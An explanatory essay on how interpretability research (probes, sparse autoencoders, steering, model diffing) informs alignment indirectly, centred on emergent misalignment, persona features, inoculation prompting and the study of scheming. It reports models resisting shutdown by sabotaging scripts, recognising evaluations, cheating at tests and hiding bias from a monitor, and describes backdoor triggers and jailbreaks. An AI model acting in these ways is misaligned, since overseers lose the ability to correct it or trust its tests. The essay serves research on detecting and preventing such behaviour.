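# How interpretability research can inform alignment without directly verifying a system

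## Direct verification and indirect contribution

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by studying its internal representations and computations. The models are neural networks, programs whose working parts are large tables of numbers. A training procedure adjusts these numbers over many examples until the network does its task well. Developers design the procedure but don't write the program it produces. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms behind the network's capabilities.

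Those mechanisms can be odd even when the results are good. Some image models identify a fish by the fingers of the fisherman holding it. A small transformer (the type of network behind today's chatbots) learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Researchers found only afterwards that it used a Fourier transform, a tool from wave mathematics that few people would think to use for addition.

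Interpretability matters to alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, because a system with a harmful aim might behave well while people are watching. Its answers would then give no sign of the aim, but examining its internals might. Researchers have long hoped to certify systems this way. Findings about a network's internals can also be useful without certifying any system, if they lead researchers to train the next model differently, distrust a test, or drop a theory about how models go wrong. Some of the disagreement over the value of interpretability comes from failing to distinguish these two uses.

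### The basic techniques

When a language model reads a passage, each layer turns the text into thousands of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. The word "bank" produces different activations in a passage about rivers than in one about loans. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recall in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers who inspected early text networks by hand found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

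Most concepts don't correspond neatly to single neurons. A network can spread one concept over many neurons and use one neuron for several concepts, so it is hard to tell what the network represents by reading neurons one at a time. To address this, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. When a model gives a puzzling answer, a researcher can list the features that were active as it produced the answer and look through them for an explanation that nobody had thought of.

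Probes are useful when a researcher already has a concept in mind. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a property. For example, a probe trained on activations from honest and dishonest answers may learn to flag dishonesty in new answers. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes pick up correlations, so a property may be readable from the activations even if the model doesn't use it.

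Steering means adding or subtracting a direction in a model's activations to change what the model does. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives an example in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Anthropic's tests had found no misalignment in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparently because the model recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between prompts like "you're in a test" and prompts that presented a real user. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations, the model seemed to stop treating the test as a test.

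Model diffing compares the internals of two models, usually the same model before and after training, to find what changed. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) cites emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples, as a change that researchers have studied this way. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies model diffing to networks of different designs, using a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns a single dictionary of features for both networks.

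### What direct verification demands

Direct verification means examining a particular system to establish whether it has a given property, such as a hidden harmful goal. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms either to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Certifying a system requires the ability to predict its behaviour, which is the harder of the two, because a guarantee that a model will not act against its users has to hold for inputs that nobody has tried.

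Verifying a system directly usually means showing that something is absent, such as a mechanism for deceiving users. Finding such a mechanism is informative even if the method is crude, but finding none is weak evidence unless the search covered nearly everything the model does. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), Nanda asks whether one would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before trusting such a negative result. He is fairly hopeful that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment where it exists, but he thinks a failed search provides little evidence that a model is aligned.

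Current coverage is far from any of those figures. In the discussion under the essay, one commenter informally estimated that the best explanations so far covered something like 20 to 50% of the tiny parts they set out to explain, and nobody in the exchange offered a higher estimate. Another commenter had suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, where a deceptive mechanism might sit. Nanda mainly doubted that anybody could get to 99.9%, but he also had two other objections. The reconstructions that sparse autoencoders produce can carry information that nobody has interpreted, for example in the exact strength of each feature, so researchers may understand less of the model than it seems. And 99.9% of a large model would include a long tail of small rules of thumb that are each sensible alone but have unknown effects in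 combination.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) borrows a scale of deception from the study of animal behaviour. A stick insect deceives through its body shape, an opossum plays dead by reflex, and a poker player bluffs to influence an opponent's beliefs. Safety researchers worry most about AI systems that resemble the poker player, because a system that chooses its deceptions with its examiners in mind may not look deceptive and can defeat their tests. But the laboratory examples available for building and checking a deception detector often resemble the opossum. For instance, researchers have trained models to misbehave whenever a trigger phrase appears, and this behaviour may be only a conditioned reflex.

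Strategic deception is hard to distinguish from habitual deception, even when researchers know the full training set-up. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which then made the decision. The training data rewarded favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to avoid the penalty by describing disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have planned this concealment, or it may have picked up a habit of harsher wording without planning to deceive. Smith and colleagues would guess it was a habit, because the training was so narrow. Strategic and habitual deception may have little in common inside the network, so a detector that works on habitual deception could fail on strategic deception. Researchers cannot yet test this because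 they lack examples they can confidently label as strategic.

A capable system might also hide its deception. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) reports a discussion group's worry that a model expecting a scan of its internals could scheme in rare moments, store the conclusions as habits, and act on them later without any deceptive reasoning for a tool to detect. Detecting thoughts of deception would not always be strong evidence of misalignment either. One reader of the *Longlist* objected that even an aligned system would probably consider deceiving its developers in some circumstances, and that active planning to do harm would be better evidence than a passing thought.

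### Nanda's case for one tool among several

Nanda no longer believes that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, though he once thought it might be the only one. He had reasoned that a sophisticated deceptive system can say whatever its examiners want to hear, but faking its internal processes seems much harder, so examiners should look at those processes. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made a similar argument. Nanda now thinks this argument depends on judging behavioural testing by a stricter standard than interpretability. Interpretability has deep problems even when a model hides nothing: the tools miss things, researchers have no ground truth for measuring progress, and most of the best results come from toy or older models. A model that tried to hide its reasoning would be even harder to interpret.

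The claim is narrower than the essay's title, since it concerns only superintelligent systems and current research paradigms. Nanda uses "high reliability" loosely, to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He does not think that behavioural methods can reach that standard either. He also leaves room for surprises, above all from large numbers of AI systems doing interpretability research. He held much the same position in an interview later in 2025. According to a summary by Wiblin, the interviewer, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead".

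Nanda proposes a set of imperfect defences that fail in different ways. Probes take so little compute that they can run on every answer a deployed model gives. When a probe flags an answer, it can trigger a check that takes more compute, such as having a second model read the first one's chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before its answer). A signal from the model's internals is useful even if it is no more accurate than the other checks, provided that it misses different cases. Interpretability can also strengthen behavioural tests, as steering did for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it can supply hypotheses when a model does something alarming, such as putting a security hole into critical code. People can then check those hypotheses by other means, so the interpretability method does not have to be reliable on its own.

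One reply argued that the essay's standard for interpretability was still too high. According to the reply, a model near alignment will tend either to help its developers finish aligning it or to fake its progress, so interpretability need only show whether deception is high and rising or low and falling. That would take far less than a full account of the network, but it would still require a validated measure of deception, and Smith and colleagues find that the labelled examples needed to validate one are missing.

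### Four links

In an indirect route, an interpretability finding changes a method, belief or decision without certifying the system concerned. The route depends on each of four things: a finding, a person who uses it, a decision that changes as a result, and an effect of that decision on safety.

In the case of Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. The people evaluating the model for misalignment could subtract that direction and test again instead of accepting the perfect score. The finding would have an effect if the second round of tests led somebody to discover and repair a fault, but no steering experiment can guarantee that.

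Any link in this chain can fail. The finding may be an artefact of the method. The people who could use it may never hear of it, or may not believe it. A commenter on Nanda's 2025 essay, for example, doubted that evidence from a model's internals, without accompanying bad behaviour, would convince anyone else that the model was deceptive. People who do believe the finding might have made the same decision without it. And a new training method adopted because of a sound finding may be no safer than the old one. Long chains are fragile because every link must hold. If each of these four links had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier links had held, the whole chain would hold about 41% of the time.

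Direct verification also helps only if several conditions hold, as the alignment researcher Rohin Shah argued in a comment on the *Longlist*. If an audit finds a model safe, the model would have been safe without the audit. If the audit finds it lethal, its developer holds it back, but a less careful developer releases something similar. For the audit to matter, people must have been uncertain about the danger, the evidence must convince most of them, and the time they gain must be enough to make a difference. Shah thought these were too many conditions and preferred using interpretability tools in training. A year later he added that he had understated the value of audits, because developers who know that a rival audits its models deeply may feel less pressure to race it.

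Direct verification and indirect contribution both need someone to act on a finding, but they differ in what the finding has to establish. A certificate of safety must be close to complete before anyone can rely on it. A finding that contributes indirectly can be partial, and can even come from a method that nobody fully trusts, as long as the person using it can check it. The indirect route then depends more on the steps that follow the finding, and a network's internals give no information about those steps.

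### From one-off questions to a longlist

In 2020, Kirk, Dorner and Gavenčiak drew an early version of this distinction by dividing alignment work into research questions and tasks. People need to answer a research question, such as "Is it optimal to tell the truth in a debate game?", only once, so they can spend years on it and use slow, clumsy methods. Tasks, such as telling whether a given AI will allow people to turn it off, come up for system after system. People must carry them out reliably and quickly, so they need strong tools that take few enough resources to use regularly.

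The clearest pair of examples concerns mesa-optimisers, which are trained models that search for ways to achieve goals of their own. Finding out whether a particular agent contains a misaligned mesa-optimiser is direct verification. Finding out whether a training process produces such agents guides everyone who might use that process, including people who never inspect the models they train.

Kirk and colleagues doubted that auditing finished models would solve alignment alone, since after a failed audit developers can only train another model and hope. Filtering models this way could also backfire if the misaligned ones that pass are especially malicious. They were more optimistic about methods that only compare models. Some alignment proposals build a strong system from a trusted weak one in many small steps. For these, it may be enough to check each change without understanding the final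 system on its own.

Nanda published his longlist on 11 March 2022, while working at Anthropic. He wrote it in one to three hours, and it collects 19 arguments he had heard that interpretability would reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI. He did not separate direct from indirect arguments, but they are grouped below by what each one relies on.

| What the argument relies on | Arguments on the list |
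|---|---|
| A verdict on a particular system | Auditing a finished model; auditing it for deception alone; informed oversight, where each step of a recursive training scheme includes a check on the system; catching misalignment early in a training run; training AIs to interpret stronger AIs |
| A verdict, and an institution that acts on it | Cooperation between developers who can inspect each other's systems; a norm that companies interpret a model before release; regulation with audits behind it |
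| A training signal taken from the internals | Human feedback that rewards the right reasons as well as the right answers; interpretability tools in the loss function, the score that training tries to reduce; eliciting latent knowledge by rewarding models whose behaviour has a short explanation |
| A finding that changes research, beliefs or plans | Speeding up other alignment research; predicting future systems; evidence for or against threat models (accounts of how AI could come to cause harm); forecasting sudden jumps in ability; two shifts in the culture of machine learning, towards understanding failures and towards noticing how little anyone understands; "microscope AI", where people learn from a network how to do a task and never deploy it |
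| No particular mechanism | The thought that understanding black-box systems can hardly fail to help |

The top two rows depend on direct verification, and the fourth row is indirect. The training arguments could be either. Nanda describes an ambitious version of the loss-function idea, in which the tool is so good that training cannot produce a model that merely games it. That would amount to verification. In the modest version, a model can game the tool, but the difficulty of doing so makes training more likely to produce an honest model. This version is indirect because it doesn't certify that any model is honest.

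A small discussion group scored the arguments out of ten. Speeding up other alignment research, an indirect argument, came first, followed by the two kinds of audit and then evidence about threat models. Regulation and cooperation between developers came last. Nanda calls the scores off-the-cuff and asks readers not to take them seriously. Auditing finished models was the most controversial of the highly rated arguments. Nanda favoured it because a model gets no feedback in training on how its thoughts look from the inside, so nothing trains it to disguise them. Others preferred to use interpretability tools in the training loop, which might steer training away from deceptive models before any became sophisticated enough to cheat.

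At a workshop for AI researchers in the summer of 2023, the organiser of one session cut the list to eleven "impact stories" and asked participants which excited them, what success would look like, and how each might fail. Popular choices included auditing, unlearning (removing knowledge from a model) and general scientific understanding. The exercise also raised questions that apply to any such story. One is how much of the model people must understand, and how completely. Finding a dangerous capability is useful even if the method is hacky, but showing that a model lacks one takes an extremely thorough search. Another is whether the application requires studying the model's internals at all, or whether prompting or further training would work as well.

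The dispute came to centre on whether other methods could do better than interpretability. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an August 2023 critique of Nanda's list, argued that they probably could, whatever the goal. A dialogue published that December, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, called the critique relevant but objected that it extended pessimism about one ambitious programme to more modest uses of model internals. Looking back, Nanda thought the main point of his list basically stood. He kept changing his mind about how much researchers should think about impact from day to day, but he preferred keeping several routes to impact in mind to reasoning backwards from a single fragile one.

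## Explaining unwanted effects of training and changing the training

Developers can make a model safer by changing how they train it, and findings about the model's internals may help them decide what to change. Emergent misalignment is a good test of this approach because researchers have found an explanation for it inside the network and have tried several remedies, only some of which use that explanation.

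Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in early 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o (trained it further on a small, specialised set of examples) using 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) then looked for the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They first showed that the effect extends well beyond code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and absurdly wrong answers. In every subject, training on the wrong answers, but not the correct ones, made the model broadly misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance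 advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning, where a model receives only a score for each answer. A score carries far less information than a worked example, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the training was drawing on something already present in the model. Consistent with this, a reasoning model rewarded for insecure code sometimes described itself in its chain of thought as having a "bad boy" persona.

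### From 2.1 million features to ten

To a human reader, "writes insecure code" and "is generally malicious" are different concepts. Wang and colleagues used model diffing to find what connects them inside the network. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version before OpenAI turns it into a chat assistant. The autoencoder had 2.1 million features, of which 64 could be active on any one token (a word or piece of a word).

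They ran the original model and the fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that might draw out bad behaviour, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. They ranked features by how much higher their average activation was in the fine-tuned models than in the original, and kept about 1,000 candidates.

An increase in a feature's activation shows only that the feature changed along with the behaviour, so the researchers tested for causes by steering the original, well-behaved GPT-4o towards each candidate feature. A second model graded the answers, counting an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Steering too strongly makes answers incoherent, so the researchers adjusted the strength for each feature to keep such answers at or below 10%. Ten features were the strongest causes of misalignment.

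To interpret the ten features, the researchers read the texts that activated each one most. The most powerful feature ranked tenth by increase in activation. It is active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains, and on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that ask the model to play a character. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others concern sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

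Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), reports that subtraction almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but did less for the one trained on bad legal information. It also reports that steering sometimes makes answers incoherent or ends them abruptly.

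Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including bad ones, from its original training text. In their explanation, fine-tuning the model on bad answers strengthens a bad character, because that is an effective way to make those answers more likely. The character's other habits then show up too, in conversations about any topic.

### How well the explanation has held up

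Wang and colleagues presented the study at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. By then others had found similar features in other models. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme had begun the same search in May 2025 and stopped when they learned of OpenAI's work. Their write-up, *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025), describes features for villains, manipulation and sarcasm in two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Removing ten such features from a single layer lowered the rate of misaligned answers substantially but not to zero. Puzzlingly, the same features also became considerably more active in the Llama model after training on good data.

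*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), a replication on four open-weight models, reports that steering a single feature could raise a well-behaved model's misalignment rate to as much as 62%, or return a misaligned model's rate almost to normal. Fine-tuning on bad data also weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant.

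A feature found by comparing a model before and after it became misaligned might reflect the misalignment without having caused it. To address this doubt, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the relevant directions before any misaligned model is trained, then intervenes on them and, for comparison, on random directions of matched size. This is better evidence that the persona exists before fine-tuning and that fine-tuning makes use of it.

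The toxic persona is only part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues found that steering with it produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people, some replies were misaligned even though the toxic persona feature was not very active. Those models were also incoherent, so the researchers think this was probably a different effect. They also note that their case was easy, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, a grader could spot it easily, and the fine-tuning was short enough that the persona features were likely to be among the largest changes.

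Two of the team, Dupre la Tour and Mossing, later described weaknesses in the diffing procedure in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025). The features that change most may not be the ones that cause the behaviour, so the shortlist could miss a real cause. The procedure also requires two closely related models, one that misbehaves and one that doesn't.

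Their alternative, latent attribution, works with a single model ("latent" is another word for an autoencoder's feature). The researcher collects prompts to which the model sometimes gives a bad answer and sometimes a good one. Ideally, one would then set each feature to its average value and see how much less likely the bad answer became. With two million features that would take too much computing, so the method estimates the change from a slope:

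$$\delta = -(g \cdot d)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d\big)$$

Here $a$ is the model's activation at one token of the prompt, $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over many prompts, and $d$ is the feature's direction. The gradient $g$ measures how quickly the loss on the answer changes with the activation, and a lower loss means a more likely answer. A feature therefore gets a high score when it is more active than usual and its activity makes the answer more likely. The researcher averages the scores over the prompt's tokens, subtracts the score for the good answer from the score for the bad one, and averages the differences over many prompts.

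Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried this on a model trained to give inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of answers, and on a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't, using 148 pairs. In both cases, the top 100 features by attribution included more that could steer the behaviour than the top 100 by change in activation, and their average effect was larger. The same feature ranked first both times. It is active on outraged political argument, and steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. This "provocative" feature seems to concern a tone as much as a character, so "persona" may be too narrow a word for what fine-tuning strengthens. The follow-up tested its features only by steering and didn't use them to change how either model was trained.

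### Which remedies needed the finding

In the OpenAI study, Wang and colleagues' simplest and best-known remedy was to take the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code and fine-tune it again on secure code. After about 120 examples, the misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. (The paper's overview gives 200 examples for full suppression.) Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, lowering the score to 0.5%, even though the original fault was unrelated to health.

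A developer could have tried this repair without a sparse autoencoder or any knowledge of the feature, using only some good data and a behavioural test to show when to stop. The persona explanation makes the health result less surprising, since good advice on any subject might weaken a bad character. The repair was incomplete. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, and on a broader set of tests some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their normal level after 180 training steps.

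The toxic persona feature itself mattered for detecting misalignment. The increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the subjects in the study. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health data or 75% of the code was bad. The feature gave an earlier signal, with its activation rising substantially at 5% bad data, when the behavioural score was still zero.

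Something similar happened with a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of cheating at programming tests. It scored zero on the main misalignment test, but the toxic persona feature was more active than in a comparable model that hadn't learned to cheat. Further tests showed that the model was also more deceptive, for example by confidently answering questions that required tools it didn't have. Those tests were behavioural, so they could have revealed the deception without anyone looking at the feature. But someone had to think of running them, and seeing that the feature was more active could give researchers a reason to do so.

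An early-warning system would have to work before anyone knew what the misbehaviour was. In a partial test, Wang and colleagues ranked features using the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 test prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100. A person would have to read the list and recognise these features as a problem, and the researchers did not know how to confirm a feature's effect on behaviour without a test for that behaviour.

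### Changing activations during training

Two methods from July 2025 use a model's internals to prevent the fault from developing. One, from Runjin Chen and colleagues, uses "persona vectors", which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. To get a vector for "evil", a researcher has the model answer a set of questions twice, once with instructions to be evil and once with instructions to be helpful. The vector $e$ is the average activation over the evil answers minus the average over the helpful ones.

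A developer could subtract this vector from a finished model's activations to suppress the trait. Preventative steering instead adds it during fine-tuning. At a chosen layer, the developer replaces the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha e$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and stops adding the vector when training ends. This strengthens a trait such as evil during training, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the vector already supplies the shift that the data would otherwise train into the model's weights.

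Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), by Helena Casademunt and colleagues, instead removes the directions for unwanted concepts from the activations during fine-tuning, so the model has to fit the data without using them. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), CAFT cut emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. However, researchers must train sparse autoencoders for each model and interpret the features by hand, and the method remains untested on larger models and on a wider range of models.

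In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) independently compared preventative steering with defences that don't intervene on the model's internals. They fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-7B on bad code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, then counted misaligned answers to general questions. Two of the rows below cover inoculation prompting, which adds a prompt to the training examples, and mixing in selected safety data. Each figure comes from a single training run.

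| Defence during training | Code | Legal | Medical | Security | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 25.3% | 19.8% | 26.3% | – |
| Preventative steering | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 97% |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.9% | 16.5% | 9.8% | 17.9% | 42% |
| Selected safety data | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 94% |

Preventative steering gave the largest average reduction. According to Kaczér and colleagues, OpenAI achieved a reduction of around 85% by steering models after training. Preventative steering also did no harm when the fine-tuning data was benign. On reading questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew, accuracy was 48.8% with the steering and 41.6% without.

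But the steering could also block learning. Kaczér and colleagues wanted a defence that stops misbehaviour from spreading but still lets the model learn its narrow task, even a bad one. When a model was trained on legal questions, the evil vector cut its rate of misaligned answers to such questions from 22.7% to 3.9%, so it learned less of the task. The results were worse in reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised a small model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66% to 91%. With a weak evil vector, accuracy stayed at 66%, and with a strong one it fell to 38%.

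These two methods depend on interpretability, but they probably did not depend on OpenAI's discovery. A persona vector comes from a pair of contrasting instructions and requires no sparse autoencoder. Jack Lindsey, who worked on persona vectors, had also supervised the Anthropic fellowship project that was finding similar features before OpenAI published. CAFT relies more on interpretation because someone has to decide before training starts which concepts are unwanted.

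### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting follows nearly the same logic as preventative steering but uses words. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add a short instruction asking for the unwanted trait to every training example, then leave it out when people use the model. In one demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers written entirely in capitalized Spanish. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered in English but still often used capitals.

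The instruction used against emergent misalignment was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It sharply reduced the broad misalignment caused by training on three different datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that the rate on GPT-4.1-mini fell from about 20% to about 3%. Kaczér and colleagues got much weaker results on their 7-billion-parameter model, as the table shows, but the method was effective on one with 32 billion parameters.

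Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the bad examples less surprising. A model told that it is evil needs little adjustment to produce an evil answer, so training changes its general behavior less. Their tests support this. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, while a very similar one that didn't mention them failed. In another experiment, after they taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, the instruction "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against learning Spanish.

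The papers suggest that this remedy came from an earlier, purely behavioural result rather than from the persona explanation. In their original study, Betley and colleagues had also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with requests that asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. That model did not become broadly misaligned in their tests. Nevan Wichers and colleagues, whose concurrent paper has the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), credit Betley's team with demonstrating the effect. Tan and colleagues regard the educational requests as a kind of inoculation.

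They still use the idea of a persona, suggesting that the model detects malign intent in the training data and moves away from its usual helpful character, and that the instruction explains the intent away. But they support this with experiments on prompts and output probabilities, and they list as an advantage that the method doesn't require intervening on the model's internals. Wichers and colleagues make the same point about preventative steering, which they consider harder to implement. The persona features make the account of inoculation more plausible, but the evidence does not show that they produced it.

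Inoculation prompting is also the method with a reported use in production. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used it in the reinforcement learning of its production models, where it substantially reduced emergent misalignment. Google DeepMind's interpretability team expects that methods like CAFT and preventative steering would need to show significant success before anyone used them in production, because they require large changes to the standard training software.

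### Finding out what a safety technique taught

A remedy can pass the usual tests without removing the fault. Dubiński and colleagues asked models the standard questions for emergent misalignment, then repeated them with cues from the training data. After fine-tuning on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation, GPT-4o looked well behaved on the standard questions. When it was told to answer in the form of a Python string, 22% of its answers were misaligned. Training on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 harmless examples worked better, but the same cue still raised the rate of misaligned answers about tenfold, to 0.41%.

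Inoculation prompting has the same weakness. In one experiment, the training data contained biographical details that led GPT-4.1 to identify itself as Hitler in 31% of answers when a particular format was present. Inoculation with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" brought this rate close to zero in most training runs. But the rate rose to nearly 100% when that instruction was put back, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could trigger the behavior. Training on answers the model had written itself, which is closer to Anthropic's use, reduced the problem in GPT-4.1 but did not remove it. In a separate test with false answers to trivia questions, the original instruction produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on the model's own answers and 21.6% after training on another model's answers.

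Interpretability could help with this problem because it concerns what the training taught the model, not only how the model scores. Google DeepMind's team proposes model diffing as feedback for people who develop safety techniques. They could compare a model before and after a technique is applied, or models trained with and without it. The team cites a comparison of this kind for reasoning training, in which the changes were concentrated in a few habits, such as backtracking. The original model could already perform these on request but was poor at selecting when to use them.

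*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) studied models trained with inoculation prompting, a safety technique. It compared the activations that various prompts produced in these models with the activations from the inoculated training examples. The closer the match, the more strongly a prompt brought back the suppressed behaviour. Similarity in activations predicted this better than similarity in wording or meaning. This could help developers search for prompts that undo their own safety training. But the evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in one family of models.

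In OpenAI's early-warning result, the toxic persona feature became more active when 5% of the training data was bad, though the standard test detected no misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on a mixture with 5% insecure code could still misbehave when given a cue. These results may be related, but the mixtures were different, so the match may be a coincidence. Measuring the feature and the response to cues in the same models would show whether the feature can reveal misalignment that standard questions miss.

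### The case for better data

Improving the training data is the strongest alternative to all these methods. Google DeepMind's team calls it an "extremely strong baseline" and says researchers must always compare their methods with it. If bad examples cause the fault, a developer can remove them or add good ones without looking inside the network.

The comparison by Kaczér and colleagues supports the objection. Their preferred defence adds ordinary question-and-answer pairs amounting to 5% of the fine-tuning data. They choose the pairs whose answers differ most in probability between a well-behaved model and several deliberately misaligned ones, then drop refusals, which had made models less coherent. The method uses only the models' output probabilities. It reduced misalignment almost as much as preventative steering did and let the model learn its narrow task in all four subjects, though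 the model's answers were less coherent than with steering. Adding safety data also did no harm in reinforcement learning.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* recommends stopping fine-tuning early, another low-effort remedy that needs no model-specific engineering. It suggests adding methods such as CAFT for high-stakes uses.

One reply is that good data can either fix a fault or hide it, as the experiments with cues showed. This applies more to adding good examples than to removing bad ones, but developers can only remove bad examples if they know which ones are bad. Google DeepMind's team argues that methods based on internals should focus on faults that better data is unlikely to fix, such as a model behaving well in training but differently in the real world. They accept that enough pressure from training will defeat any intervention on activations, but are more hopeful about nudging a model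 towards one of two solutions that both fit the data. They suggest testing whether a method can change what a model learns when the data and the training objective stay the same.

Their other reply is that developers can use interpretability to improve the data. If activation of the toxic persona feature rises, a developer could inspect the dataset before the model misbehaves. Vetter and colleagues studied the text from which a model first learns its characters. They searched one million web documents from a public training collection for those most closely linked to the persona features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Developers could train a model without such documents and see whether it still becomes misaligned after learning to write insecure code.

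## Testing assumptions about how and why models misbehave

Retraining is a sensible response to misbehaviour only if the developer knows roughly what went wrong. Suppose a coding model puts a security hole into the code that monitors it. The model might have been scheming, which means covertly pursuing its own aim, or it might have been confused. Google DeepMind's interpretability team calls investigating such cases the "science of misalignment".

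A developer who catches a model scheming needs to raise the alarm and look for the same aim behind the model's other behaviour, because fixing one piece of code would leave the aim in place. If the model was confused, clearer instructions or an extra check may be enough. The developer must also convince people who can halt a project, and they will want good evidence, which is easy to supply when a model misbehaves constantly. But a schemer that acts only when it predicts it won't be caught produces a few scattered incidents, which look much like a harmless model's occasional mistakes.

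The team describes its goal as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". Showing that a model never schemes would be direct verification and would require near-complete coverage. An investigator studying one incident has a transcript, a short list of possible causes and the chance to rerun the episode with one thing changed. This narrower inquiry suits interpretability, which the team considers good at finding unexpected causes but weak at giving complete or precise accounts. Clearing a model of one incident is just as narrow and provides little evidence about the next incident.

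A single incident can still bear on a threat model, because threat models rest on assumptions about why models act as they do. One common assumption is that capable systems will resist shutdown, since a system that stays switched on can achieve more of almost any goal. How far an incident supports this depends on how well the rival explanations predict the same incident. With $S$ for scheming, $C$ for confusion and $E$ for the observed behaviour, Bayes' rule gives:

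$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(C \mid E)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(C)} \times \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid C)}$$

If a scheming model and a confused one would each disable a shutdown script nine times in ten, the likelihood ratio is 1, and seeing a model disable the script shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether it is scheming or confused. Investigators need tests on which the two explanations predict different behaviour.

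### Why models resisted shutdown

Palisade Research, which studies risky behaviour in AI systems, gave models maths problems on a simulated computer. Partway through, the model saw a notice that asking for the next problem would shut it down. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on, sometimes even after a warning to comply. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a fuller study of thirteen models, in which o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time.

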